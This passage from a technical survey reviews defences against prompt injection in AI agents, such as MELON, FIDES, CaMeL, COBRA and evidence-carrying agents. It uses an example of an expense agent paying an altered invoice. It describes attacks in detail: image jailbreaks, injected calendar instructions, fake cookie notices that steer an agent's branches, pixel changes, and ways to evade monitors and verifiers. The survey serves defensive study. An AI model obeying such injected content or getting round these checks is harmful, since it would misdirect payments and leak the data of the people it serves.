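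The researchers trained a standard anomaly detector on these four numbers from 10,000 harmless image-question pairs. It blocks inputs that look unlike the training data, so it needs no examples of attacks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector reduced the success rate of FigStep, which prints a forbidden request in an image, from 84.0% to 7.2% on one benchmark. No attack tested succeeded more than 14.2% of the time on any benchmark. FlowGuard blocked 2.4% of harmless inputs and took about 1.3 seconds per input.

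FlowGuard needs only the model's token probabilities, not its weights or activations. Some commercial services return the most likely tokens with their probabilities, and this was enough on GPT-4.1-mini, where 10.4% of attacks succeeded on average. The researchers also tested attackers who knew the defence and had the weights. These attackers could produce harmful output or make the four numbers look normal, but not both.

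All these attacks were jailbreaks, not injected tool calls. The expense agent's normal work might also look anomalous to the detector. A model given only the words "pay the attached invoice" would probably ask for the missing file, and one given only the image would describe it. Together, the words and image should produce a tool call, which neither response alone predicts. Yeon and colleagues trained the detector on everyday photographs and questions, so a developer would have to retrain it on the agent's own tasks and measure the false alarms again.

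Even then, the altered invoice would almost certainly pass. It differs from a genuine invoice only in a few digits, which should barely affect the first token of the response.

### Repeating the step and comparing the actions

Counterfactual replay can work as a live check on any model, including a commercial one, if the harness holds back the proposed tool call until it has compared the results.

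#### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, reasoned that when an injection succeeds, the agent's next action depends mainly on the injected content, with little influence from the user's request. MELON therefore runs each step twice. The normal run includes the user's request and everything the tools have returned. The masked run keeps the tool results but replaces the request with a neutral task, such as summarizing the results and carrying out any instructions in them. If both runs produce a similar tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, and MELON stops the agent.

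The two runs may make the same call at different times, because the normal run may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's. MELON therefore stores every call from the masked run and compares the normal run's later calls with all of them. It compares their meaning instead of their exact wording, and ignores some arguments. For emails, it compares the recipients but not the text.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, MELON reduced the success rate of the strongest attack against a GPT-4o agent from 51.03% to 0.95%. But the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 54.05% to 32.91%, partly because MELON ends the whole run when it detects an injection. The second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, though it can happen at the same time as the first.

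MELON interfered with 9.28% of harmless tasks. In every such case, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues reasonably regard such requests as real security risks, but MELON would still block tasks that users had asked for.

The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's written answer, without a tool call. In ten, the agent reused information it already had in the normal run but made a new call to fetch it in the masked run, so the calls didn't match. In the other eight, the agent invented either a piece of information or a tool.

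The paper calls MELON a provable defence, but the proof is for a version that averages similarity over many masked runs. If the average similarity is 0.3 for harmless actions and 0.7 for injected ones, and the alarm threshold is 0.5, the chance of an error with *n* runs is at most exp(−2*n* × 0.2²). For 100 runs, this is about 0.03%. The bound assumes that errors are independent between runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same content each time. A hundred extra model calls per step would also be too expensive for most agents.

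#### AgentSentry

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the content as well as the user's request. After a tool returns new content, AgentSentry replaces the request with a question about whether the content tries to control the agent. The model has to quote any passages that do and state what action they would cause. AgentSentry then deletes those passages and can compare four versions of the step, which combine either the user's request or the question with either the original or the cleaned content.

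The most important comparison keeps the user's request and changes only the content. In one test, a user asked the agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to a stranger. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the lunch event. It still proposed both actions when AgentSentry removed the injected passage, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread email, but it didn't propose this with the passage removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action. The agent continued from the cleaned content and arranged the lunch. AgentSentry also checks for gradual changes over three consecutive steps, in case the injection doesn't take effect immediately.

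With AgentSentry in place, none of the 949 attacks in a newer version of AgentDojo succeeded on any of three models. For each model, the 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from 0% to 0.39%. AgentSentry interfered with 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless tasks. In the same evaluation, MELON interfered with 23.71% of them on GPT-4o, well above the figure its developers reported. On the office tasks, the agent completed 92.32% of the user's tasks under attack when AgentSentry let it continue from cleaned content, compared with 55.36% when AgentSentry stopped the run.

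On harmless tasks, the defense increased the average time from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds, the number of model calls from 4.49 to 8.04, and the number of tokens by a factor of about 2.5. Protection was also weaker in longer workflows, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks to evade AgentSentry's mechanisms. Nineteen of these worked on the undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of them. In the two it missed, the attacker had supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact, with no instruction attached. AgentSentry found no passage to delete, so the cleaned content was identical to the original and the agent proposed the same action.

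#### Applying replay to images

All published results for MELON and AgentSentry come from tests on injections in text that tools returned. Zhu and colleagues considered a benchmark with images but dropped it because the best image attacks at the time rarely succeeded on it. Repeat-After-Me has since shown that image attacks can be much stronger.

A developer could adapt MELON by keeping the employee's photograph in the masked run, although it arrives in the user's message instead of a tool result. AgentSentry is harder to adapt because it has to delete the suspicious passage and leave the rest intact. An image-editing model can do this with printed text. In tests by Lu and colleagues, one removed the injected instructions so well that no attack succeeded, but it took almost 13 seconds per image. Computed pixel changes, however, contain no passage for the model to quote.

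MELON also has trouble telling honest invoices from altered ones, because every invoice is a request for payment. If the masked run carries out any instructions it finds, it might try to pay an honest invoice. The normal run would request the same payment, so MELON would block it, as it would for an altered invoice. If the masked run only summarized the page, MELON would let both invoices through.

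AgentSentry would probably let the altered invoice through as well, for the same reason that it missed the false recipients. Removing the account number from the image and running the step again would not distinguish an altered invoice from a genuine one. The payment would change or fail in both cases, because the agent takes the account number from the image. To detect the fraud, the harness has to compare the number with a record that the criminal could not change.

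## Tracking untrusted image content across several models

Before the harness can check the account number on the altered invoice, it needs a record that the number came from the photograph, even if several models have handled the number since. Taint labels carry this record with the data from source to sink. The account number on a genuine invoice gets the same label as the one on an altered invoice, so labeling doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

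Most experiments with taint labels and related controls have used only text. The main exceptions are two studies of computer-use agents, whose models read screenshots. The case for applying the same rules to a photographed invoice rests on reasoning about the design, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

### The rule for combining labels

An output carries the most restrictive label among its inputs. With 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted data, the rule is

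label(output) = max(labels of inputs)

In the expense agent, the system prompt and the employee's typed request have the label 0, and the photograph has the label 1. Anything the model writes after receiving all three has the label max(0, 0, 1) = 1. This holds even if the photograph had no effect on the answer, because the harness can't detect which parts of the input affected it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to every model response for this reason.

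A label can hold more detail than 0 or 1. It can list everyone who could have written a piece of data, and combining two pieces merges their lists. A message that draws on the request and the invoice would carry the label {employee, supplier}. A developer could then write a rule to reject any account number that someone outside the accounts department could have influenced. For secrets, the label lists the people who may read the data, and combining two pieces keeps only the names on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

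Costa and colleagues' FIDES system can label each field of a tool result separately, but a photograph has no fields, so one label has to cover the whole image.

FIDES also treats user messages as trusted by default, which is reasonable for typed requests. But the expense agent's photograph arrives inside the user's message, so this default would mark the supplier's text in the image as trusted. The developer has to label the image and the typed text separately.

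### How a routed system loses the label

Suppose the company adopts model routing to save money. A vision model describes the photograph in words. A router reads the description and picks a text model, which writes the payment call.

| Step | Inputs | Correct label of the output | Label if the description becomes a user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model describes the invoice | Photograph, standing instructions | 1 | 1 |
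| Router picks a text model | Description, employee's request | 1 | 0 |
| Text model writes the `pay_invoice` call | Description, employee's request | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows what happens if the harness forwards the description as an ordinary user message. The harness then labels the description according to the role of the message that contains it. The payment call gets the label 0, so a check on labels lets it through, even though the account number came from the supplier. To prevent this, the harness has to store the original label with the description and apply the rule again to everything the next model writes.

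Schwarz calls this mistake trust inheritance, in which one component accepts another's output without checking it. Schwarz recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until something explicitly reclassifies it. But the experiments used only text, so the warning about images is based on an argument about system design. No one has measured how often deployed agents make this mistake with image descriptions.

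The router creates a less obvious problem. It chooses a model after reading the description, so the photograph can influence the choice. An attacker might make an invoice look routine so that it goes to a cheaper model that is easier to manipulate. The difference in how easily the models are manipulated could be large, as the Repeat-After-Me results showed. This is implicit influence, and under the max rule both the choice and everything the chosen model writes have the label 1.

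A router could avoid this by using only information that the supplier doesn't control, such as the employee's typed request or the department that sent it. It would have to ignore the file's size and format, because the supplier may control those too.

### Why labels spread to almost everything

The max rule can raise a label but never lower it, so once the photograph is in the conversation, every later output has the label 1, including the payment, the confirmation email, and any note the agent saves. Researchers call this label creep.

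A policy that forbids every consequential tool call with the label 1 would also block legitimate payments. Costa and colleagues measured how such policies affect task completion on AgentDojo. With no attack present, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 93.3% of the messaging tasks without a policy and 20.0% with one.

Labels could spread less if the harness could identify which messages influenced a response. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that estimates this, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so that it carries only their labels. This could keep the photograph's label off an email unrelated to the invoice, but not off the payment, which depends on the photograph.

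### Keeping untrusted content away from the planner

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models, a planner that calls tools but never reads untrusted content and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content but has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context, which allows more flexible control over information flow. CaMeL and FIDES use this design.

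#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL in 2025. As Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe it, the planner receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent reads anything else. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and enforces limits on the data. For the invoice, the program might contain these steps:

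1. Have the quarantined model read the supplier's name and the total from the photograph.
2. Look up that supplier's account number in the company's records.
3. Call `pay_invoice` with the name, the account number and the total.
4. Email the employee to confirm the payment.

An instruction in the photograph can't add a fifth step, because the planner finished the program without seeing the photograph. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. The photograph can still affect the values that the program passes to its tools:

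| Part of the payment | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to call `pay_invoice` | Program written from the employee's request | 0 |
| `payee` | Photograph | 1 |
| `amount` | Photograph | 1 |
| `account` | Supplier records, searched by the name in the photograph | 1 |

The last label is correct even though the supplier can't write to the company's records, because the photograph supplied the name that determined which record the program retrieved. FIDES likewise labels a tool's result by combining the labels of the tool's arguments with those of the data the tool read. A policy that required the label 0 for `account` would therefore block a sensible design, so the developer needs an exception that accepts any account number belonging to an approved supplier. With that exception, the policy would still stop a payment to a criminal's own account, but not a payment to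 the wrong approved supplier.

CaMeL has difficulty when the user's task depends on instructions in untrusted data. If the employee asks the agent to do whatever the attached letter requires, the planner can't write the program in advance.

#### FIDES

FIDES calls its planner again after each step, so the planner can adapt to what the tools return. If a result would raise the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass this name to another tool, and the harness substitutes the value just before the call. A policy can then set different requirements for each argument. For example, it could require a trusted recipient for an email but accept untrusted text in the body.

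Sometimes the planner has to learn something about a hidden value before it can continue. FIDES lets it ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no or to one of several listed options. A yes or no carries one bit and one of four options carries two, which is too little to hold an instruction. FIDES records the form alongside the taint label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

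Restricting the form of an answer doesn't make the answer true. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values (about 27 bits), and a false number fits the required form as well as a genuine one. Even a single bit can be enough for an attacker. If the planner's query is whether the invoice has an approval stamp, an attacker can control the answer by forging the stamp.

The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed without an attack.

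| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, with policy | FIDES, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the ordinary agent under the same policies. But FIDES averaged about 50%, compared with about 84% for the agent that had no policy. In the travel tasks, the policy allowed most of the tools to use untrusted data, so FIDES gained little from hiding it, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel score to 68%.

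With the policies on, no real injection succeeded, while 152 succeeded against the ordinary agent without them. This is good evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are correct. It is weaker evidence that a developer would choose the right labels, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The tested version also left out the restriction to fixed forms of answer, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most of these tasks.

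### Agents that work from screenshots

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume each tool has a clear meaning. A call to `pay_invoice` is obviously a payment, but a computer-use agent might make the same payment by clicking a point on the screen. The same click on another page might close an advertisement. Such an agent also normally looks at the screen before every action, which CaMeL doesn't let its planner do.

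Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents in a system called CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. When the program runs, a vision model describes the screen, and a second model compares the description with the planner's prediction and outputs yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. CaMeL-NOVA limits the danger of having one model turn an image into text for another by keeping that text away from the planner.

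Planning for every situation makes the programs much longer. They averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The programs also missed some situations. Of the 109 OSWorld benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, it completed 28% on the first attempt with CaMeL-NOVA and 57% within five attempts.

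Isolation probably also slightly lowered the success rate of UI-TARS, a small open-weight model. UI-TARS completed 29.0% of all tasks with isolation and 24.4% without it, but the isolated version had three attempts per task. Its first attempts alone would give about 22%.

#### Steering the agent down an existing branch

An attacker who can't add a step to the program may still influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In another, the researchers used computed pixel changes to make the vision model return a false position for a button.

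The researchers tried two checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other used additional models to verify it. The false cookie notice got past the first check on some types of advertisement. The second check couldn't reliably distinguish it from a real notice without also rejecting harmless pages. The pixel attack evaded both checks. The study gives no overall success rate, but it shows directly that image content can misdirect an agent whose planner never sees the image.

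The expense agent could have the same weakness. If its program pays stamped invoices and sends unstamped ones to a manager, an attacker can forge a stamp to make the program take the payment branch.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested 74 attack cases. The attacks succeeded in 90.5% of cases against an ordinary computer-use agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA. In one group, the attacks changed only a value, like the account number on the altered invoice, and left the action and its destination correct. The success rate for this group was 96% against both agents. Isolating the planner gave almost no protection because these attacks didn't need to change the plan.

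Their own system, COBRA, adds limits on which sites and tools each branch may use and which values it may send. It sets these limits before the agent sees any untrusted content. Software outside the models checks every web request and MCP call against them. The agent may still click a false button, but the software blocks the resulting request if it breaks the branch's limits.

None of the 199 attacks tested against COBRA succeeded. By the Wilson formula, the upper limit on the success rate of attacks like these is about 1.9%. COBRA's success rate on the benchmark's harmless tasks was 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's. But on a broader set of 361 computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA.

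The protection depends on correct limits, which a language model writes. In a check of 30 cases, the limits were right in 28, too strict in one and too loose in one. COBRA also can't verify the vision model's output. If a shop's checkout request contains only item numbers, the software never receives the price, and the agent has to rely on the price it reads from the screen.

### Passing labels between agents

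Some companies divide a task among several agents, each with its own model and instructions. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested labels that follow the work from one agent to the next. The system builds a graph of the tasks, messages and tool calls, and copies labels along every connection, even when an agent summarizes or rewrites something. It removes labels only under a fixed rule. It holds back irreversible actions, such as sending data outside the company, until it has checked the whole path that led to them.

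Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The best of three other defences left it at 27.5%. When the researchers let only three of the seven labels pass between agents and kept the rest local, SafeFlow's rate rose to 22.8%. This is the best available measurement of how much incomplete label propagation can weaken the defence, though it comes from text, not image descriptions. The researchers also describe a failure in which the graph is missing a connection, so SafeFlow can't link the events. A harness that forwards an image description as a new user message would create the same gap.

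SafeFlow also blocks held-back actions when untrusted content reaches a planner or router. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the routed expense agent from using the image description to choose a text model.

A language model assigns SafeFlow's initial labels, so an attacker can try to hide the evidence from it. In tests, three such attacks succeeded 22.7% of the time on average. The harmful goal in these benchmarks was often in the request itself, whereas the expense agent receives a legitimate request and a malicious photograph. The standard labels don't cover payments, but a larger set of 14 labels includes financial transfers. The larger set reduced the average attack success rate to 8.9% and raised false alarms from 5.9% to 7.4%.

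#### Keeping the check outside the conversation

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) studies personal agents that might reveal private information, and shows why a model shouldn't decide for itself whether a privacy check applies. In one attack, a stranger shares a document and invites the agent to fill in its section. The agent treats this as ordinary collaboration and writes private details into the document, without classifying the invitation as a request for them.

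Their defence, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner, and a summary of two records inherits the restrictions on both. Whenever the agent tries to write or send something, code outside the model checks the destination. If necessary, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns only a verdict on whether the text is safe to release. FlowSeal cut the leak rate in the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and leak rates ranged from 0% to 3.3% across all the tests. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative. The researchers also prove that private data can't reach an unauthorized person unless the separate model makes a mistake.

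For the expense agent, this kind of check would apply to the `body` of an email. It would not stop the altered invoice, because sending money to the wrong account doesn't reveal a secret. The study leaves prompt injection to other defences, so its figures don't cover an image that tells the agent to send out company records. In principle, code that checks every outgoing message would also check an email containing those records.

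FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, checks its policy in ordinary code before each tool call, so Shim and colleagues seem mistaken in criticizing it for leaving enforcement to the language model. They are right that FIDES was designed to defend against injected content, whereas the attacks in their study come through ordinary conversation.

### Reconstructing the path after a run

An agent may store untrusted content and use it much later. Suppose the expense agent reads on an invoice that a supplier has changed banks and saves this as a note. In the next session, it retrieves the note and uses the new account number, even though the photograph is not in the conversation. If the harness stored the note without its label, the number looks like the company's own information.

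*Ghost in the Agent*, published in April 2026, presents NeuroTaint, which looks for such paths in the records of completed runs. Its main data structure is a provenance graph, in which each tool call is a node and the connections record which untrusted source influenced which later step. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels with the content and restores them when the agent retrieves it, even days later.

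NeuroTaint then examines each sensitive tool call. It first tests for explicit flow, starting with the method that needs the least computation. Where possible, it adds a unique marker to untrusted text and searches the tool's arguments for that marker. It next looks for shared wording, and then for similar meaning in case a model has paraphrased the text. Finally, it compares the arguments with small sections of the source, because a comparison with a whole page may miss a single harmful sentence.

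If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It gives a language model the original history and a copy in which neutral text replaces the untrusted source, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. This resembles counterfactual replay, but NeuroTaint has the model predict the result instead of running the agent again. The model also estimates the confidence score.

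The researchers built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content should influence a sensitive call, and in the other half it should not. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implicit influence found | Flows across sessions or agents found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 37 of 40 | 28 of 30 |
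| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 17 of 40 | 5 of 30 |

The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers designed TaintBench around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for and used FIDES as a detector, although FIDES is meant to block unsafe calls during a run. FIDES reported nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which lowered its recall. On two older benchmarks, which test whether an agent behaved unsafely, the two systems scored almost the same. TaintBench is still useful evidence that a record of possible paths can't reliably show which content influenced a call, especially after the content has passed through memory.

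NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the tool call and the untrusted source share a topic but have no causal connection. It might make the same error when an expense agent takes an amount of $1,240.00 from its purchase order and the photographed invoice shows the same total. The matching numbers would look like an explicit flow from the photograph, even though the agent used the trusted source.

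The study excludes attacks through images, and the tests for explicit flow need text to compare. For a photograph, NeuroTaint could use an OCR transcript, but the transcript may differ from what the agent's model read. Computed pixel changes would add no words to the transcript, so NeuroTaint would have to detect their influence with the second test, by replacing the original image with a blank or clean one.

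## Deciding whether a tool argument may be used

A taint label can show that an account number came from a photographed invoice, but not whether the agent may send money to that account. The total on the same invoice has the same label, and the expense agent normally has to use that total. The harness therefore needs a rule for what evidence is good enough for each argument.

### A separate rule for each argument

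*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a monitor that assigns each tool argument a role. A target is where an action is directed, such as a recipient, a file path or an account. A command is something the tool will run, a credential is a secret, and content is text that the tool only passes on. Two other roles cover arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. Each role requires a minimum level of trust. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a website and email the summary to the user's boss. The website may supply the body of the email but not the recipient.

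PACT combines trust levels as cautiously as the max rule combines labels, but a developer can make an exception by naming a trusted procedure that certifies a value. The certificate covers one failed check for one role, and the value keeps the record of its original sources. In the expense agent, the result of searching the supplier records inherits the photograph's label. The search could certify that the account number belongs to an approved supplier, for use in `account` only.

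The expense agent's rules might look like this:

| Argument | May the invoice supply it? | What has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| `payee` | Yes | An approved supplier with an unpaid order |
| `account` | No | That supplier's record |
| `amount` | Yes | The order and the delivery note |
| `to` | No | The login of the employee who made the request |
| `body` | Yes | A check that it contains no unrelated company data |

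PACT's roles don't quite fit `amount`, which neither directs the payment nor merely describes it. These rules keep the criminal's account number on the altered invoice from reaching the bank. If a supplier really has changed banks, someone has to update the record first, preferably after calling the supplier on a phone number already on file.

In controlled tests with correct labels, PACT stopped every attack and allowed every harmless task. Without roles, it allowed only 40% of the harmless tasks, and security fell to 80% when it didn't track sources across steps.

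Fan and colleagues also ran PACT on AgentDojo, where software had to infer the roles and sources. On the three strongest models, PACT stopped all attacks and the agent completed 38.1% to 46.4% of its tasks, compared with 28.9% to 30.9% under CaMeL and 46.4% to 59.8% with no defence. There were only 27 injection tasks, and the published rates imply that the undefended agents resisted 24 to 26 of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how PACT affects task completion than of how well it stops attacks. In a separate check on 20 real tools, the software identified 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly, so for an agent with two tools, a developer would do better to write the rules by hand.

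### When a trusted source supplies the wrong value

A value can come from a trusted record and still be wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to the user's manager. The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is trusted, so a check on sources accepts the address. The expense agent would make the same kind of mistake if it paid the wrong approved supplier.

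IntentFlow extracts a list of what the user authorized in the request and compares each important tool argument with it. In 50 test attacks that used wrong values from trusted documents, a check that looked only at where values came from let all 50 through, while IntentFlow let none through. On a main set of 200 attacks, IntentFlow reduced the success rate from 50.5% to 12.0%. None of the 134 attacks on arguments that direct an action succeeded. The 24 successful attacks changed only content, such as the subject of an email.

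The IntentFlow tests used correct lists of what the user wanted and correct labels for injected documents, so the figures measure the comparison and not the harder job of interpreting a request. If a user asked only to pay the attached invoice, IntentFlow would have nothing to compare the payment details with, so it would have to block the payment or ask the user. In one test of unresolved destinations, blocking let 14 of 30 harmless requests through and asking the user let 28 through, assuming the user always answered correctly. A purchase order could give the expense agent something to compare the invoice with, because it records what the company agreed to buy before the invoice arrived.

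### Evidence-carrying agents

A forged approval stamp or an ordinary misreading can also lead the model to make a wrong call. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, propose evidence-carrying agents, in which the model may suggest a tool call but cannot supply the evidence that authorizes it. The process has five steps:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. A schema for that type of call lists the facts that must be true for it to be safe.
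3. Separate verifiers examine the original input and issue a certificate for each fact they can support.
4. Fixed rules compare the certificates with the list and allow the call, ask the user or block it.
5. The harness logs the decision and the evidence.

For an email, the schema requires a trusted recipient, content that the user intended, and a permitted attachment. The verifiers are conventional programs that run OCR or read a web page's code or accessibility tree (the description that browsers provide for screen readers). A certificate records what the verifier found, where and when it was found, the confidence level, and whether the source is trusted. For example, an OCR program might certify with 93% confidence that a page contains the words "Pay Vendor A" and label them untrusted.

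The system allows the call only if every fact on the list has a certificate with enough confidence and trust. If evidence is missing but the action is reversible, it asks the user. It blocks the call if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing. The model's own text never counts as evidence. When the researchers let the model issue its own certificates, every unsafe action in their replays went through, just as with no defence.

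The published schemas cover clicking, typing, opening an address, sending a message and extracting data, so the developer of the expense agent would have to write one for payments. That schema has to require that the account number match the supplier's record. If it required only that the number appear on the invoice, the fraud would succeed, because an OCR verifier would correctly certify that the criminal's number is printed on the altered invoice.

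#### What the bound says

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that an unsupported claim by the model turns a refusal or a question into permission:

Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ *δ*_schema + *δ*_impl + Σ *ε*ₚ

Here *δ*_schema is the chance that the schema lacks a necessary rule, *δ*_impl is the chance that a call bypasses the check through a flaw in the implementation, and *ε*ₚ is the chance that the verifiers wrongly certify fact *p*. The sum covers only the facts that lack support. Suppose the chance of a missing rule is 0.01, the chance of a bypass is 0.001, and two facts are false, each with a verifier error rate of 0.02. The limit is then

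0.01 + 0.001 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.051

or 5.1%. If one of the two facts were true, its verifier couldn't cause a wrong approval, and the limit would drop to 3.1%. The addition is valid even if the errors tend to happen together.

The limit is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. A developer might measure a 2% error rate for a verifier on ordinary invoices, but an attacker can choose an image that the verifier is more likely to get wrong. Several attacks in the study fooled a particular verifier every time. For those attacks its error rate is 100%, so the formula gives no protection.

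#### What the tests showed

No unsafe action got through in any of the main tests of the finished system, but the tests are not equally realistic.

| Test | Unsafe cases | Unsafe actions allowed | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks on the verifiers, after hardening | 1,700 | 0 | 0.22% |
| 200 end-to-end tasks | 140 | 0 | 2.67% |
| 120 tasks in a live browser | 85 | 0 | 4.3% |
| 7,488 replays that assume correct certificates | 4,805 | 0 | 0.08% |

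The paper correctly calculates the limits from the number of unsafe cases, but often prints them beside the total number of tasks. Using all 200 end-to-end tasks would have given a misleading limit of 1.9%, because 60 of them contained nothing to block. Those 60 harmless tasks all succeeded. In the browser, the system allowed 30 of 35 harmless actions and referred the other five to the user.

The attacks on the verifiers are the most demanding test. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks succeeded. After the researchers made four fixes, such as a check for letters that look alike, none of 1,700 attacks did. The 0.22% upper limit on the success rate applies only to this mixture of 17 attack types with 100 variants each. For any single type, the upper limit is about 3.7% by the Wilson formula. (The paper's figure of 2.6% matches a one-sided limit.) The fixes targeted weaknesses that the same team had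 found, so the result is weak evidence about new types of attack.

The replays have the lowest upper limit but are the weakest evidence, because the rules block unsafe actions almost by definition when the certificates are correct. The replays mainly confirm that the code implements the rules.

#### When only one verifier can check

The system accepts a claim about where something came from only if at least one verifier finds a trusted source and none finds an untrusted one. If two verifiers each fail 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail in only 0.04% of cases. But an attacker who controls the whole page can make them fail together. Combined attacks on two verifiers without the relevant fixes succeeded in all 100 attempts.

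Even after hardening, the system's defense depended heavily on agreement between verifiers. Four of the five types of attack on the accessibility tree still fooled that verifier every time, and only other checks stopped them. When the system used only one verifier, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief succeeded. In a separate test of a simpler parser, 428 of 600 attacks on the structure of its data succeeded, though the attacker would already need to control part of the infrastructure.

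Software can compare a web page's code, accessibility tree and visible image, but a photographed invoice has only the image. A second OCR program wouldn't help, because it would read the false account number just as accurately. The number has to be checked against a source outside the photograph, such as the supplier record or the purchase order.

Missing rules are another practical risk. When GPT-5.4 wrote schemas for 12 new tools, it found only 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had listed, or 88% under looser matching. Attack testing and a final expert review filled the gaps, taking the expert less than a minute per tool. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that a person still confirm financial transfers.

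### Allowing only familiar behaviour

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to learn from past runs what each tool call requires, instead of having a developer write it down. (It is unrelated to AgentSentry, which repeats steps with suspicious content removed.) A classifier first checks the sequence of tool calls and the source of each argument. If the result is unclear, a second check compares sensitive values, such as recipients and account numbers, with those seen in earlier legitimate runs. A language model judges any calls that remain unclear by comparing them with the user's request.

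In the paper's main result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. These figures come from a version that was fitted on the same runs it was tested on. Agent-Sentry allowed a smaller share of harmless runs when tested on runs from these benchmarks that were not used to fit it.

| Classifier and test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
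|---|---|---|
| Rules, same runs for fitting and testing | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Rules, new runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Machine learning, new runs from the same benchmarks | 91.2% | 69.1% |
| Rules, fitted only on a different dataset | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Machine learning, fitted only on a different dataset | 90.9% | 64.4% |

On the researchers' own, much larger dataset, the machine-learning version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless runs. The share of attacks blocked varied little between these tests, but the share of harmless runs that Agent-Sentry allowed depended heavily on how closely they resembled earlier runs. A company that regularly takes on new suppliers would likely get more false alarms than one that pays the same ten every month.

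Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from, which is not allowed in evidence-carrying agents. It partly compensates by searching the text of outside content for the argument's value, but this search can't cover a photograph unless the harness runs OCR first.

The language model that judges unclear cases checks whether a value comes from a command or a claim of authority, and accepts values from ordinary descriptive content. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in place of the real one.

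### Having a second model check each call

AgentVisor, the system by Ying and colleagues, needs no past runs. A second model reviews every proposed call using the developer's instructions, the user's request and a short, structured history. It never receives the raw outside content, so an injection in that content cannot reach it directly. The model checks in turn whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's goal, and whether the arguments match the people and targets already established.

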